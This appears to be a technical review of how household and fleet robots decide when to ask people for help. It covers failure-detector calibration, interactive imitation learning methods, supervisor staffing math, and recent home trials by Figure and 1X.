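In the physical tests, an arm had to put a cup in one of two bins and insert a table leg into one of two holes. The table shows the share of each run's steps that a person controlled, averaged over runs.

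| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Table leg into hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger probably asked so often partly because there were two good ways to do each task, so its policies could disagree when nothing was wrong. The comparison between UPS and HG-DAgger depends on how human effort is counted. The rates count each question as one step and leave out the time the HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and half of the runs include one question. If answering a question should count as 20 steps of control, UPS's rate for the table leg rises from 0.05 to about 0.10, which is higher than HG-DAgger's. Counting the time spent watching would make UPS's rate the lower one again.

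Corrections also became training data for a small network that adjusts the policy's movements. Over 40 trials with the cup, success was 35% for the original policy, 75% with UPS and its questions, and 85% after this training. Most of the improvement came from choosing better among the policy's own movements and asking what the person meant. Before the training, the robot correctly requested a correction in 6 of the 40 trials and carried out a wrong movement in 3. Afterwards it requested no corrections and carried out a wrong movement in 6, even though the researchers had recalibrated the threshold, as the method requires. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a robot can become more capable while becoming worse at recognizing its remaining failures.

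The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. If the world model wrongly predicted that a badly aimed table leg would slide into its hole, the robot would proceed without asking. Cosmos Policy's value was wrong in a similar way, often favouring failed actions.

### Learning from past interventions

A robot can also learn from experience when asking helps. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) apply this to a robot that explores and maps unknown places, a task that involves no manipulation. They use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded runs without trying out new behaviour. The recordings came from 134 simulated missions. From the robot's recent movement and local map, a network learns the long-term value of sending an alert or carrying on. It also predicts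 how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add, which are close to p and s in the value-of-help rule.

The training reward is 1 for a step in which the explored area grows and −1 otherwise. If an alert leads to an intervention and the area then grows by Δ, the reward is

r = 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ))

so even a tiny gain earns more than 6. Alerts cost the robot something only when the person's help brings no progress or when the robot gets going again without help. Interrupting someone for a small gain is therefore always worthwhile in training, which differs from the rule above. An ignored alert even earns 1 if the robot stays stuck, so the robot does not learn to stop asking someone who never answers.

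The reward also credits the person with progress the robot might have made alone. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

The study of novices and experts used only simulation, with artificial helpers modelled on 27 real operators. Compared with a fixed rule that sends an alert when the robot barely moves or stops finding new ground, the learned policy increased the explored area by 17% with expert helpers and 14% with novices. Recovery time after an alert fell from 71 to 29 seconds with experts and from 101 to 41 seconds with novices. However, the simulated helpers always responded at once.

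In the physical study, 20 participants, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had found. The table gives averages per session. Workload was measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which lower scores are better.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
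| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Alerts reduced workload compared with no alerts, because participants no longer had to keep checking on the robot. The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful, even though better timing improved the results.

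### When the helper is late, wrong or tired of alarms

UPS and KnowNo assume truthful answers, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the person always names the best way to pick up the food. But in Jiang and colleagues' physical study, even with the learned policy, only 63% of alerts led to both an intervention and progress, although the participants were there to supervise the robot. If requests bring useful help at that rate, the threshold for the untouched glass rises from 12% to about 16%. Wrong answers raise it further, and if the person is wrong more often than the robot, asking makes things worse.

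People are often willing to help robots. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), a user study with a malfunctioning robot, participants gave the robot the help it needed, but 24 could not imagine having it at home, mostly because it did nothing useful there. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) found that people usually helped a street robot. The few who refused either didn't want to push it or hadn't understood what it was asking for. Both problems could arise in a kitchen, where a robot might ask someone to move a heavy pot or describe its problem in terms that only its engineers understand.

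Willingness to help also varies with the person and the moment. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) used data from an online study to predict who would help a robot in an office, and when. Its model outperformed simpler ones by a factor of 1.5, and the robot received more help while asking 1.2 times less often. In the value-of-help rule, this means estimating q for each person instead of assuming it is 1.

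The studies with arms give little evidence of how false alarms affect a helper over weeks. ThriftyDAgger's participants were told to answer every chime, and their sessions lasted about ten minutes. Jiang and colleagues note that badly timed requests can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding. This could change which detector is best. The monitor from the theory section caught 35 of 50 failures, and 42% of its alarms were real. If the helper came to answer only 42% of alarms, matching the share that were real, they would prevent about 15 failures. A stricter threshold that caught only 30 failures but raised 19 false alarms would make 61% of alarms real. If the helper then answered 61% of them, they would prevent about 18 failures.

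## Simulated and physical fleets sharing a few remote supervisors

A company can offer a household a remote operator who answers when nobody at home does. One operator per robot would cost more than most chores are worth, so many robots have to share a few operators. One robot's request for help can then make another robot wait.

### Assigning people to robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen et al., 2022) was the first paper to formalize this problem for robots that learn from the help they receive. In its setup, M people supervise N robots running the same policy, with M much smaller than N. At every time step, an allocation rule assigns people to robots, with at most one robot per person and one person per robot.

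If the robot can still work, the person steers it, and the recorded actions become training data. If it is stuck, for example because it has dropped its object out of reach, the person does a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of steps and yields no training data.

To compare allocation rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort (ROHE), the expected value of

(M/N) · (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total time people spend helping)

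In most of the experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 600 tasks and receive 200 units of help. The return on human effort (ROHE) is 0.1 × 600/201, or about 0.30. If the robots completed the same 600 tasks with 100 units of help, the ROHE would be about 0.59.

The ratio can mislead, because a fleet that never asked for help and completed only 100 tasks would score 0.1 × 100/1 = 10. Hoque and colleagues saw one rule reach a very high ROHE early in a run, when the fleet had completed few tasks and had probably requested almost no help. The ratio also leaves out the time supervisors spend on duty but idle. If 20 people shared the same 200 units of help, the ROHE would double to 0.60, although the wage bill would double too.

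### Priority scores in Fleet-DAgger

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules that differ mainly in how they score each robot's need for help. At every step the software ranks the robots by score. Once a person starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time to prevent constant switching, and they stay longer if the robot still ranks high. The remaining people go to the highest-ranked robots that have no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

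The scores draw on constraint violation (C), which means that the robot is stuck; uncertainty (U), the disagreement among an ensemble of policies; and risk (R), a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will get stuck. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger helps the most uncertain robots first and the stuck ones afterwards. The paper's own rule, C.U.R., helps stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk. With one free person, one stuck robot and one uncertain robot, Fleet-EnsembleDAgger would leave the stuck robot idle, while C.U.R. would let the uncertain one continue alone. C.U.R. ignores stuck robots for a while at the start of training, because people's time is better spent giving demonstrations to a poor policy than resetting stuck robots.

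Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking with a humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot and turning a cube with a robotic hand. The supervisors were software agents that had already mastered the tasks. C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest ROHE on all three, in one case 8.8 times that of a competing rule.

The researchers then ran each trained policy for another 10,000 steps with hard resets but no steering. The table shows how many tasks each policy completed.

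| Allocation rule during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Software supervisor, for comparison | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation used about as much supervisor time as C.U.R. and trained a humanoid policy that was almost as good and a hand policy that was better. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger did worse than random allocation on both, though it may have used less supervisor time. Choosing robots by uncertainty therefore doesn't reliably produce better training data than choosing them at random.

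In the physical trial, four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart each pushed a small cube to a target. Two of the researchers supervised over the internet, using a keyboard to choose one of four pushes. C.U.R. again led on every measure, but only by a small margin. The uncertainty score in this trial was the entropy of one network's probabilities for the four pushes. The researchers suggest that uncertainty worked less well with people because a person may pick any of several equally good pushes. The score can then be high even when the robot doesn't need help.

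They also varied the number of simulated supervisors from 1 to 50. With only one, the two kinds of walking robot got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them. Increasing the number of supervisors from 25 to 50 made little difference to how many tasks were completed, and ROHE was highest with 10.

### Supervisors who work differently

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors act alike. *Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning* (IIFL; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. If one person pushes a block clockwise around an obstacle and another pushes it anticlockwise, a policy that averages their actions will push it into the obstacle. IIFL's policy instead learns an energy function E, which is low for actions a supervisor would take and high for others. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−E), so two different good actions can both be likely.

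To measure uncertainty, IIFL trains two such policies on different samples of the data and computes the Jeffreys divergence between them:

D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over policy 1's actions + average of (E₁ − E₂) over policy 2's actions

Suppose there are two possible actions, left and right. If both policies give both actions an energy of 0, D is 0, even though repeated samples include both actions. If policy 1 gives left an energy of 0 and right an energy of 2, and policy 2 does the reverse, each picks its preferred side 88% of the time and D is about 3.0. Like velocity-field disagreement, the score does not measure variation that both policies have learned.

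In a simulation with 100 arms stacking cubes, the ten software supervisors formed four groups that gripped the cube by different faces. IIFL completed 26.7 stacks on average and had a ROHE of 7.84, compared with 7.0 stacks and 2.30 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. When supervisors were allocated at random, IIFL's policy completed none. Judging by the reported figures, every supervisor was busy for the whole run under all three methods, so each method received the same amount of help. At any moment ninety arms had no supervisor, so it mattered which ten did.

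With four physical arms and two people, IIFL pushed a block to its target 36.3 times per trial, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, and its return on human effort (ROHE) was 0.71, compared with 0.13. An energy-based policy that received only hard resets reached the target 20.3 times, so the type of policy accounted for much of the gain. IIFL took about a second to compute uncertainty for 100 robots, compared with 0.003 seconds for the ensemble.

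### Thresholds based on each task's record

A robot that is good at opening drawers and bad at turning on taps shouldn't use the same threshold for asking for help with both. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system that sets a threshold for each task. A world model predicts several possible futures. One network predicts whether these futures lead to failure, and a novelty score measures how much they differ from familiar situations. The network learns from past interventions, treating the moments just before a person took over as signs of failure.

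The novelty threshold is a percentile θ of the scores on validation data:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2x)

where x is the share of the task that the robot did without a person. If x is 0.5, the score flags the most unusual 8.4% of situations, and if x is 0.9, it flags 5.8%. The paper prints the human share in place of x, probably a misprint, since this would make the monitor less strict on tasks where people intervene more.

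Over three rounds of use, the policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on a physical arm. With help on request, the success rate was above 95% in both. Earlier methods with fixed thresholds either asked for help too often or completed fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues calculate ROHE from the number of interventions, so their values can't be compared with those for Fleet-DAgger. Their tests show when a robot should ask for help, but not how a few people should divide their time among simultaneous requests.

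Tying the threshold to people's interventions is promising for a new home, because a person can choose not to intervene after a false alarm. However, the first round needed a person watching all the time, which on the physical arm meant watching 60 rollouts for each of ten tasks.

### Physical fleets in 2026

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. A teleoperator, who may need months of training, steers any robot that needs help from a virtual-reality station. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets the scenes and uses a small keyboard to request takeovers. A model trained on the floor operator's past requests can also request takeovers.

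After one or two rounds of training on the collected data, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a fridge. They completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. The 12-to-1 ratio of robots to teleoperators depends on the floor operator. In a home, the household would have to do that operator's work.

The same people can also supervise more robots if each robot asks for help less often. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots improved a shared policy after initial training by experts, with no further human steering. People only labelled attempts as successes or failures and reset the scenes. The software finds moments in successful runs that resemble those just before failures, and trains more heavily on them. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so the robots failed about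 one-twelfth as often. The test robots had supplied no training data, but they did the same tasks as the training robots, so the result doesn't show that requests would fall as much in unfamiliar homes.

In the 96-robot run, local equipment faults occurred every 22 minutes on average but took up only 1.3% of robot time. If each fault affected one robot, a robot had a fault about every 35 hours and lost about 27 minutes each time.

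### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a company has 100 household robots, and each asks for help twice an hour for three minutes. The 200 requests take 600 minutes of work per hour, which keeps 10 people busy on average. If the company employs 12, they are busy 83% of the time.

Requests don't arrive evenly, so some robots wait even when there are enough people on average. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, estimates how long. Let b be the average length of a request and a the average number of people needed, here 10. Then

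P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(M−1)/(M−1)! + X), where X = (a^M/M!) · M/(M − a)

average wait = P(wait) · b/(M − a)

As the number of people needed approaches the number on duty, M − a approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Requests per hour | People | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 91% | 68% | 123 s |
| 200 | 12 | 83% | 45% | 40 s |
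| 200 | 13 | 77% | 29% | 17 s |
| 200 | 15 | 67% | 10% | 4 s |
| 400 | 22 | 91% | 57% | 51 s |
| 400 | 24 | 83% | 30% | 13 s |

Removing one person from a team of 12 supervisors triples a robot's average wait for help. Larger teams are more efficient. When supervisors are busy 83% of the time, a robot waits a third as long with a team of 24 as with a team of 12.

If the robots move to new homes and ask twice as often, the company needs 20 people to keep up, and more to keep waits short. Suppose it still has 12. The queue would eventually level off, because the fleet has a fixed size and a waiting robot sends no further requests. Each robot would work for 12 minutes, wait about 10, and get 3 minutes of help. At any moment, about 40 of the 100 robots would be waiting.

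### Why a miscalibrated score harms a fleet twice

A badly calibrated failure score sends supervisors to the wrong robots. Suppose a shiny worktop in one home raises every score, so that successful runs score 0.8 and failing runs 0.9, while in another home successful runs score 0.3 and failing runs 0.4. The ranking is perfect within each home, but every successful robot in the first home ranks above every failing robot in the second.

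The scale of the uncertainty score varied widely between Datta and colleagues' benchmark tasks. For three of the four tasks, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the fleet's uncertainty. IIFL's threshold was 0.12 for a robot balancing a ball and 2.28 for the four-legged robot, 19 times as high. Scores would probably differ less between homes than between these robots, but a company cannot assume that the same score means the same thing in two kitchens.

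Converting each home's scores to percentiles would put them on a common scale, but robots in every home would then request help equally often, even if one fails 1% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. Calibrating probabilities in each home would solve this, but it requires outcomes recorded in that home.

Even with good probabilities, the most urgent failure may not be the likeliest, because some failures waste more time than others. In the earlier example, a broken glass wastes 15 minutes, a fallen plastic cup wastes 2, and a helper succeeds 95% of the time. If a robot with the cup has a 50% chance of failing, help saves 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 minutes on average. If a robot with the glass has a 15% chance, help saves 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 minutes, so the glass should come first. But if the glass needs three minutes of help and the cup needs one, helping with the cup saves more per minute of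 the person's time.

False alarms also lengthen the queue. Suppose 80 of the 200 requests per hour are for real failures. If a change of homes raises the number of false alarms from 120 to 320, the total doubles and the company needs 20 people, although there are no more real failures. With 12 people, even an increase from 200 to 220 requests per hour raises the average wait from 40 seconds to about two minutes. Robots then spend a combined 323 more minutes waiting per hour, or about 16 minutes for each extra request. A false alarm that takes up three minutes of a person's time can therefore add several times that to the fleet's total waiting time.

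### Waiting safely

Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors switch between robots instantly, understand each situation at once and work without network delay. With real supervisors, each robot also has to wait for a connection and for the supervisor to understand the scene.

In Fleet-DAgger, an uncertain robot without a helper continues with its own policy, whereas in HELP, a robot that needs a takeover discards its planned actions and goes into standby until the teleoperator connects. Continuing is reasonable if the alarm is probably false and a mistake would do little harm. Standing by is better if the robot can stop safely. If stopping would do harm, for example by leaving a fridge open, the robot first has to reach a safe state by itself, in this case by closing the door.

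When a robot should ask for help also depends on the length of the queue. Suppose the robot can safely hold a full glass for one minute. With 12 people on duty, it has a 77% chance of reaching someone in that time, and with 11 people it has a 51% chance. By the rule for single robots, it should ask when its chance of failure is above 14% in the first case and 18% in the second. A threshold chosen when the queue is short would therefore be too low when the queue is long, even if the robot estimated its chance of failure accurately.

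Network trouble can also interrupt help that has already begun. HELP keeps the robot's control loop separate from network traffic, and a small model assists the teleoperator when commands arrive late or not at all.

### When many robots ask at once

The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but robots in a fleet share software and cloud servers, and often work around the same mealtimes. If requests double between six and eight in the evening, a team sized for the daily average will fall far behind.

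A faulty software update is worse because it can affect every robot at once. If all 100 robots called for help at the same time and each needed three minutes, 12 supervisors would take 27 minutes to help them all. The average wait would be 11 minutes, and the last four robots would wait 24. Most of the supervisors needed for such a day would have nothing to do on every other day, so the robots must be able to wait safely for a long time or return to the previous software version.

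Releasing an update to a few robots first limits the damage from a bad update. Ten robots normally send about 20 requests an hour, give or take four or five. If the update doubled their rate, the company would see about 40 in the first hour, which is too many to be chance. With those 20 extra requests, the whole fleet would send 220 an hour, and the average wait would rise to about two minutes, which is unpleasant but manageable.

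An update can also make robots ask for help too rarely. A detector that reads the policy's hidden states, as SAFE does, may give meaningless scores after the policy changes. If those scores are too low, the queue empties while failures rise, and the fleet looks to operators as if it is doing better than usual. Before sending the update to the other 90 robots, the company would have to compare the number of failures households report as well as the number of requests.

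## What trials and products in real homes show

Companies have begun to test household robots in homes, but they publish more about how often the robots finish chores than about how well the robots predict failure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that most demonstrations show robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings. It advises against assuming that skills transfer to other settings unless someone has shown that they do.

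### Figure's trial in 30 rented homes

Figure, a California company that builds humanoid robots, tried to show such transfer with a model called Helix 2.5. On 17 September 2026 its founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores there without any new training. Figure had first trained the model on Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour, and then trained a separate version for each of three chores on data from other places. The robots were therefore doing chores they had been trained on, but in new homes and with new objects.

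Under the rules described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), each chore used one fixed version of the model in all the homes, and graders gave no partial credit. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety or the robot ran out of time, with limits such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. For comparison, Figure ran the same tests on a model with the same design and chore data but no training on Index. The table gives the counts from Figure's chart, as reproduced in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

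| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | all four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

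Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that these numbers come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

The homes may also have been easier than customers' homes. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and used only the furniture it found there. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes the footage as still looking like 30 well-lit show homes.

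According to the same article, Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home. That is a weak result, because each home had 14 trials on average. Even with a success rate of only 20% in a given home, the robot would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent trials.

Tony Zhao, who runs the competitor Sunday Robotics, criticised the results, saying that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that the results prove imitation learning does not generalize, because he thinks a system that generalizes works every time in a new place. Almost no robot policy meets that standard, and the jump from 8% to 56% is still large. But both critics are right that a household could not leave this robot to work alone.

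The household could leave the robot alone more safely if the robot predicted its failures. If a perfect detector had flagged all 183 failed attempts before they began, the household would have had 237 finished chores, 183 requests for help and no failed attempts. Without a detector, it would have had the same 237 finished chores and 183 unannounced failures.

### Retries without requests for help

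Infobae's account of the trial mentions neither a predicted chance of success nor a request for help. It reports that the robot corrected itself, for example by backing up to change its position or walking around a bed to fix a badly placed fold. Figure presented this as a qualitative improvement and did not give a retry rate. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in the demonstration video the robot missed its last toy, then tried again from another angle without stopping to ask for help, and succeeded.

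An outsider cannot count the retries from the footage. Adcock posted four hours of video, or about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials if it showed them all, but 智东西 reports that folding four towels took more than five minutes in one clip. Unless Figure sped up the footage, it shows only some of the trials.

Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, claims that Figure's robot pauses to ask for clarification when it is uncertain. Without a count of those pauses and of the failures that happened without a pause, it is unclear whether the robot asks at the right moments. Asking about vague instructions would also have helped little in the trial, because each chore was fixed in advance.

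Requests for help could make a large difference in long chores. A single toy left on the floor made the whole trial a failure. If the robot had the same independent chance with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate would mean that it put away about 93.7% of them. The chance of missing exactly one toy would then be

14 × 0.063 × 0.937¹³ ≈ 38%

A robot that detected the miss and got help with one toy would therefore finish 78% of the chores instead of 40%. If it detected only 70% of such misses, it would finish about 66%. The real gain would probably be smaller because misses come in groups. For example, a robot that cannot reach behind one home's sofa may miss four toys there.

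### Similar in familiar tests, different in new ones

A good result in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how much a policy's performance will drop in unfamiliar ones. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, tested versions of this policy with parts of the training data removed and measured how often each followed its instruction in conditions like those in training and in unfamiliar ones.

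| Version of π0.5 | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 86% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 86% | 80% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from fixed robots in many other homes | 66% | 33% |

The first two versions each followed 86% of instructions in familiar conditions. An engineer who calibrated them there would have underestimated one version's rate in unfamiliar conditions by 8 points and overestimated the other's by 6. For the last version, an estimate made the same way would have been twice the actual rate. Data from many homes reduced the drop in performance in unfamiliar conditions, but only a test there could show how much remained.

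These rates measure whether the robot chose the action the instruction asked for, so a robot that reaches for the right cup and then drops it can still be counted as correct.

### How to test a robot's confidence in new homes

No published study appears to compare a manipulation robot's predicted failure rate with its actual failure rate in homes not used for calibration. A search can miss recent papers, and companies may have unpublished data of this kind. The closest evidence comes from tests that deliberately changed conditions in laboratories and simulators, where false-alarm rates often rose well above their targets.

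Figure's trial had much of what such a study needs. The company froze the model before the tests, kept the test objects out of the training data, and defined success in advance. It would also have needed to choose the confidence score and alarm threshold beforehand, and to record the predicted chance of success before each trial and at set points during it, such as before each towel.

The robot would have to carry on after each alarm, unless something was about to break or someone could get hurt, so that the company could count false alarms. Whoever judges success should not see the predictions, because an ambiguous fold might look worse to someone who has just read a confidence of 20%.

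The size of the study depends more on the number of homes than on the number of trials. Trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation ρ, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. With m trials in each of H homes, the information is worth

effective trials = H·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

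independent trials. Suppose a company runs 10 trials in each of 30 homes and ρ is 0.3. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 trials carry as much information as about 81 independent ones. If 56% of them succeed, the margin of error is about 11 points. Someone who treated the 300 trials as independent would calculate a margin of about 6.

A robot that predicted a 65% chance of success on average would look overconfident by the second calculation, but by the first its error could be due to the choice of homes. A robot that predicted 70% on average would look overconfident by both calculations.

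More trials in the same 30 homes would help little, since even a thousand in each would give only as much precision as just under 100 independent trials. Spreading 300 trials over 100 homes would reduce the margin of error to about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 140 homes with 10 trials in each.

The correlation between trials in the same home is unknown for Figure's trial, because it can't be calculated from totals alone. If it were 0.3 and every home had 14 trials, the 420 trials would give about as much information as 86 independent trials, and the true success rate in such homes could plausibly be between 46% and 67%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the advantage from training on Index.

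Checking calibration takes more data than estimating one success rate. Splitting the 300 trials into five groups by confidence leaves 60 per group, or two per home. If trials from the same home still have a correlation of 0.3 within a group, each group is equivalent to about 46 independent trials, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is too wide to reliably distinguish a group that succeeded 60% of the time from one that succeeded 70%.

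### Right on average and wrong in every home

With an average success rate of 56%, a correlation of 0.3 also means that success rates vary between homes with a standard deviation of about 27 points. For example, the robot might succeed 83% of the time in half of the homes and 29% of the time in the other half.

Suppose the robot gives every attempt a 56% chance of success. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated across all the homes, because 56% of the attempts succeed, but it is 27 points too low in every home of the first kind and 27 points too high in every home of the second. If the robot calls a person only when its estimated chance of success drops below 50%, it never calls for help in the second kind of home, even though most attempts there fail.

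A study should report the calibration error in each home as well as the overall calibration curve. Ten trials per home are too few to measure one home's error, because the margin would be about 31 percentage points. They are enough to estimate how much the error varies between homes, because an analyst can subtract the variation expected from chance.

Figure's 30 homes would also have been enough to set a 5% threshold counting each home as one data point, but the threshold would apply only to later homes that resembled the rented ones.

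### NEO and the expert whom the owner books

Customers' homes would be a better sample than rented ones, and the first humanoids for sale to households are close to delivery. 1X opened pre-orders for its robot NEO in late October 2025. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the order page offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month and that 1X plans to start US deliveries in 2026. It treats these dates as company plans, not as evidence that many households have the robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, put the deliveries at the end of the year.

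NEO will arrive with basic skills, but Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. For tasks beyond its basic skills, 1X offers Expert Mode, which SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes. The owner books a session with an expert employed by 1X in the United States and admits them by voice or through the phone app. The expert then controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. The owner can also steer the robot with a headset from anywhere.

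So the owner has to ask for help, and has to predict before the task starts that the robot will need it. The simplest way to predict this is to check whether NEO already has the skill. This is much like using the demonstration count in Keller and colleagues' tests. The count showed which tasks a policy could not do, but not which attempts at a familiar task would fail.

Suppose a household gives its robot 20 tasks a day. Two are unfamiliar and succeed 20% of the time, and the other 18 succeed 90% of the time. Without help, the robot fails at an average of 3.4 tasks a day, 1.6 of them unfamiliar and 1.8 familiar. If the owner books an expert for only the two unfamiliar tasks, and the expert succeeds 95% of the time, the average falls to 1.9, of which 1.8 are familiar tasks. To reduce those failures, NEO would need to detect them itself.

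Expert operators can also fail. In an early trial with journalists, NEO took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania reports that a person was controlling the robot during all of these tasks. If a company assumed its experts always succeed, its robots would ask for help too often. Under the rule from the studies with people, a drop in the helper's success rate from 95% to 85% raises the threshold for asking about the glass from 12% to 22%.

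Booked sessions help the company because it can spread them over the day and avoid some of the queues that form when robots in a fleet ask for help at random moments. 1X does not appear to have published how often its experts take over, or how often NEO fails when no expert is connected. Either number alone could mislead. For example, the takeover rate would look low if owners gave up on chores instead of booking an expert.

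### What a remote helper sees

Every remote session shows the inside of the home to someone who doesn't live there. The expert looks through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye height. 1X promises to blur people, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face does not hide the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table. The software that finds people to blur can also make mistakes in an unfamiliar room, as a failure detector can.

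The robot cannot enter forbidden rooms even when it works alone, so it cannot clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to it. A different design could let the robot into the bathroom but disable remote access there. If the robot then got stuck, it would have to wait until someone came home.

Privacy belongs in the cost of a request, along with the time it takes. In the earlier example, a broken glass wasted 15 minutes, answering a request took one minute, and the robot asked when its chance of failure exceeded about 12%. Suppose the family would rather lose five minutes than let a stranger look into the kitchen. The request now costs them six minutes, and the threshold rises to

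0.05 + 6/15 = 45%

A remote request is never worthwhile for the plastic cup, because dropping it wastes only two minutes. If someone at home can answer, both thresholds stay the same. The robot should therefore use different thresholds depending on who will see the request. The family has to decide how much of a burden a request is, because calibration data doesn't include that.

False alarms also reduce privacy. If every alarm connected a remote expert, a robot with about one false alarm a day would give a stranger needless access to the home some 350 times a year. Keeping 1X's rule that the owner must admit each expert would prevent this, but it adds a delay, so it works only when the robot can wait safely. The owner would also have to respond while away from home, which is when a slow robot is most useful. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and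 argues that this matters less if they work while nobody is home.

The same reluctance affects calibration. 1X uses expert sessions to train its model, and its founder, Bernt Børnich, expects people who buy NEO in 2026 to share data from their homes. Sharing is optional, and the company promises that the robot works without it. If families with small, crowded flats decline more often than families with large, tidy houses, the company will set its thresholds mostly on data from the houses, and a 5% false-alarm rate there may not hold in the flats. The company could still check calibration without images if the robot sent only its predicted chance of success on each task and whether the family reported that the task had worked.
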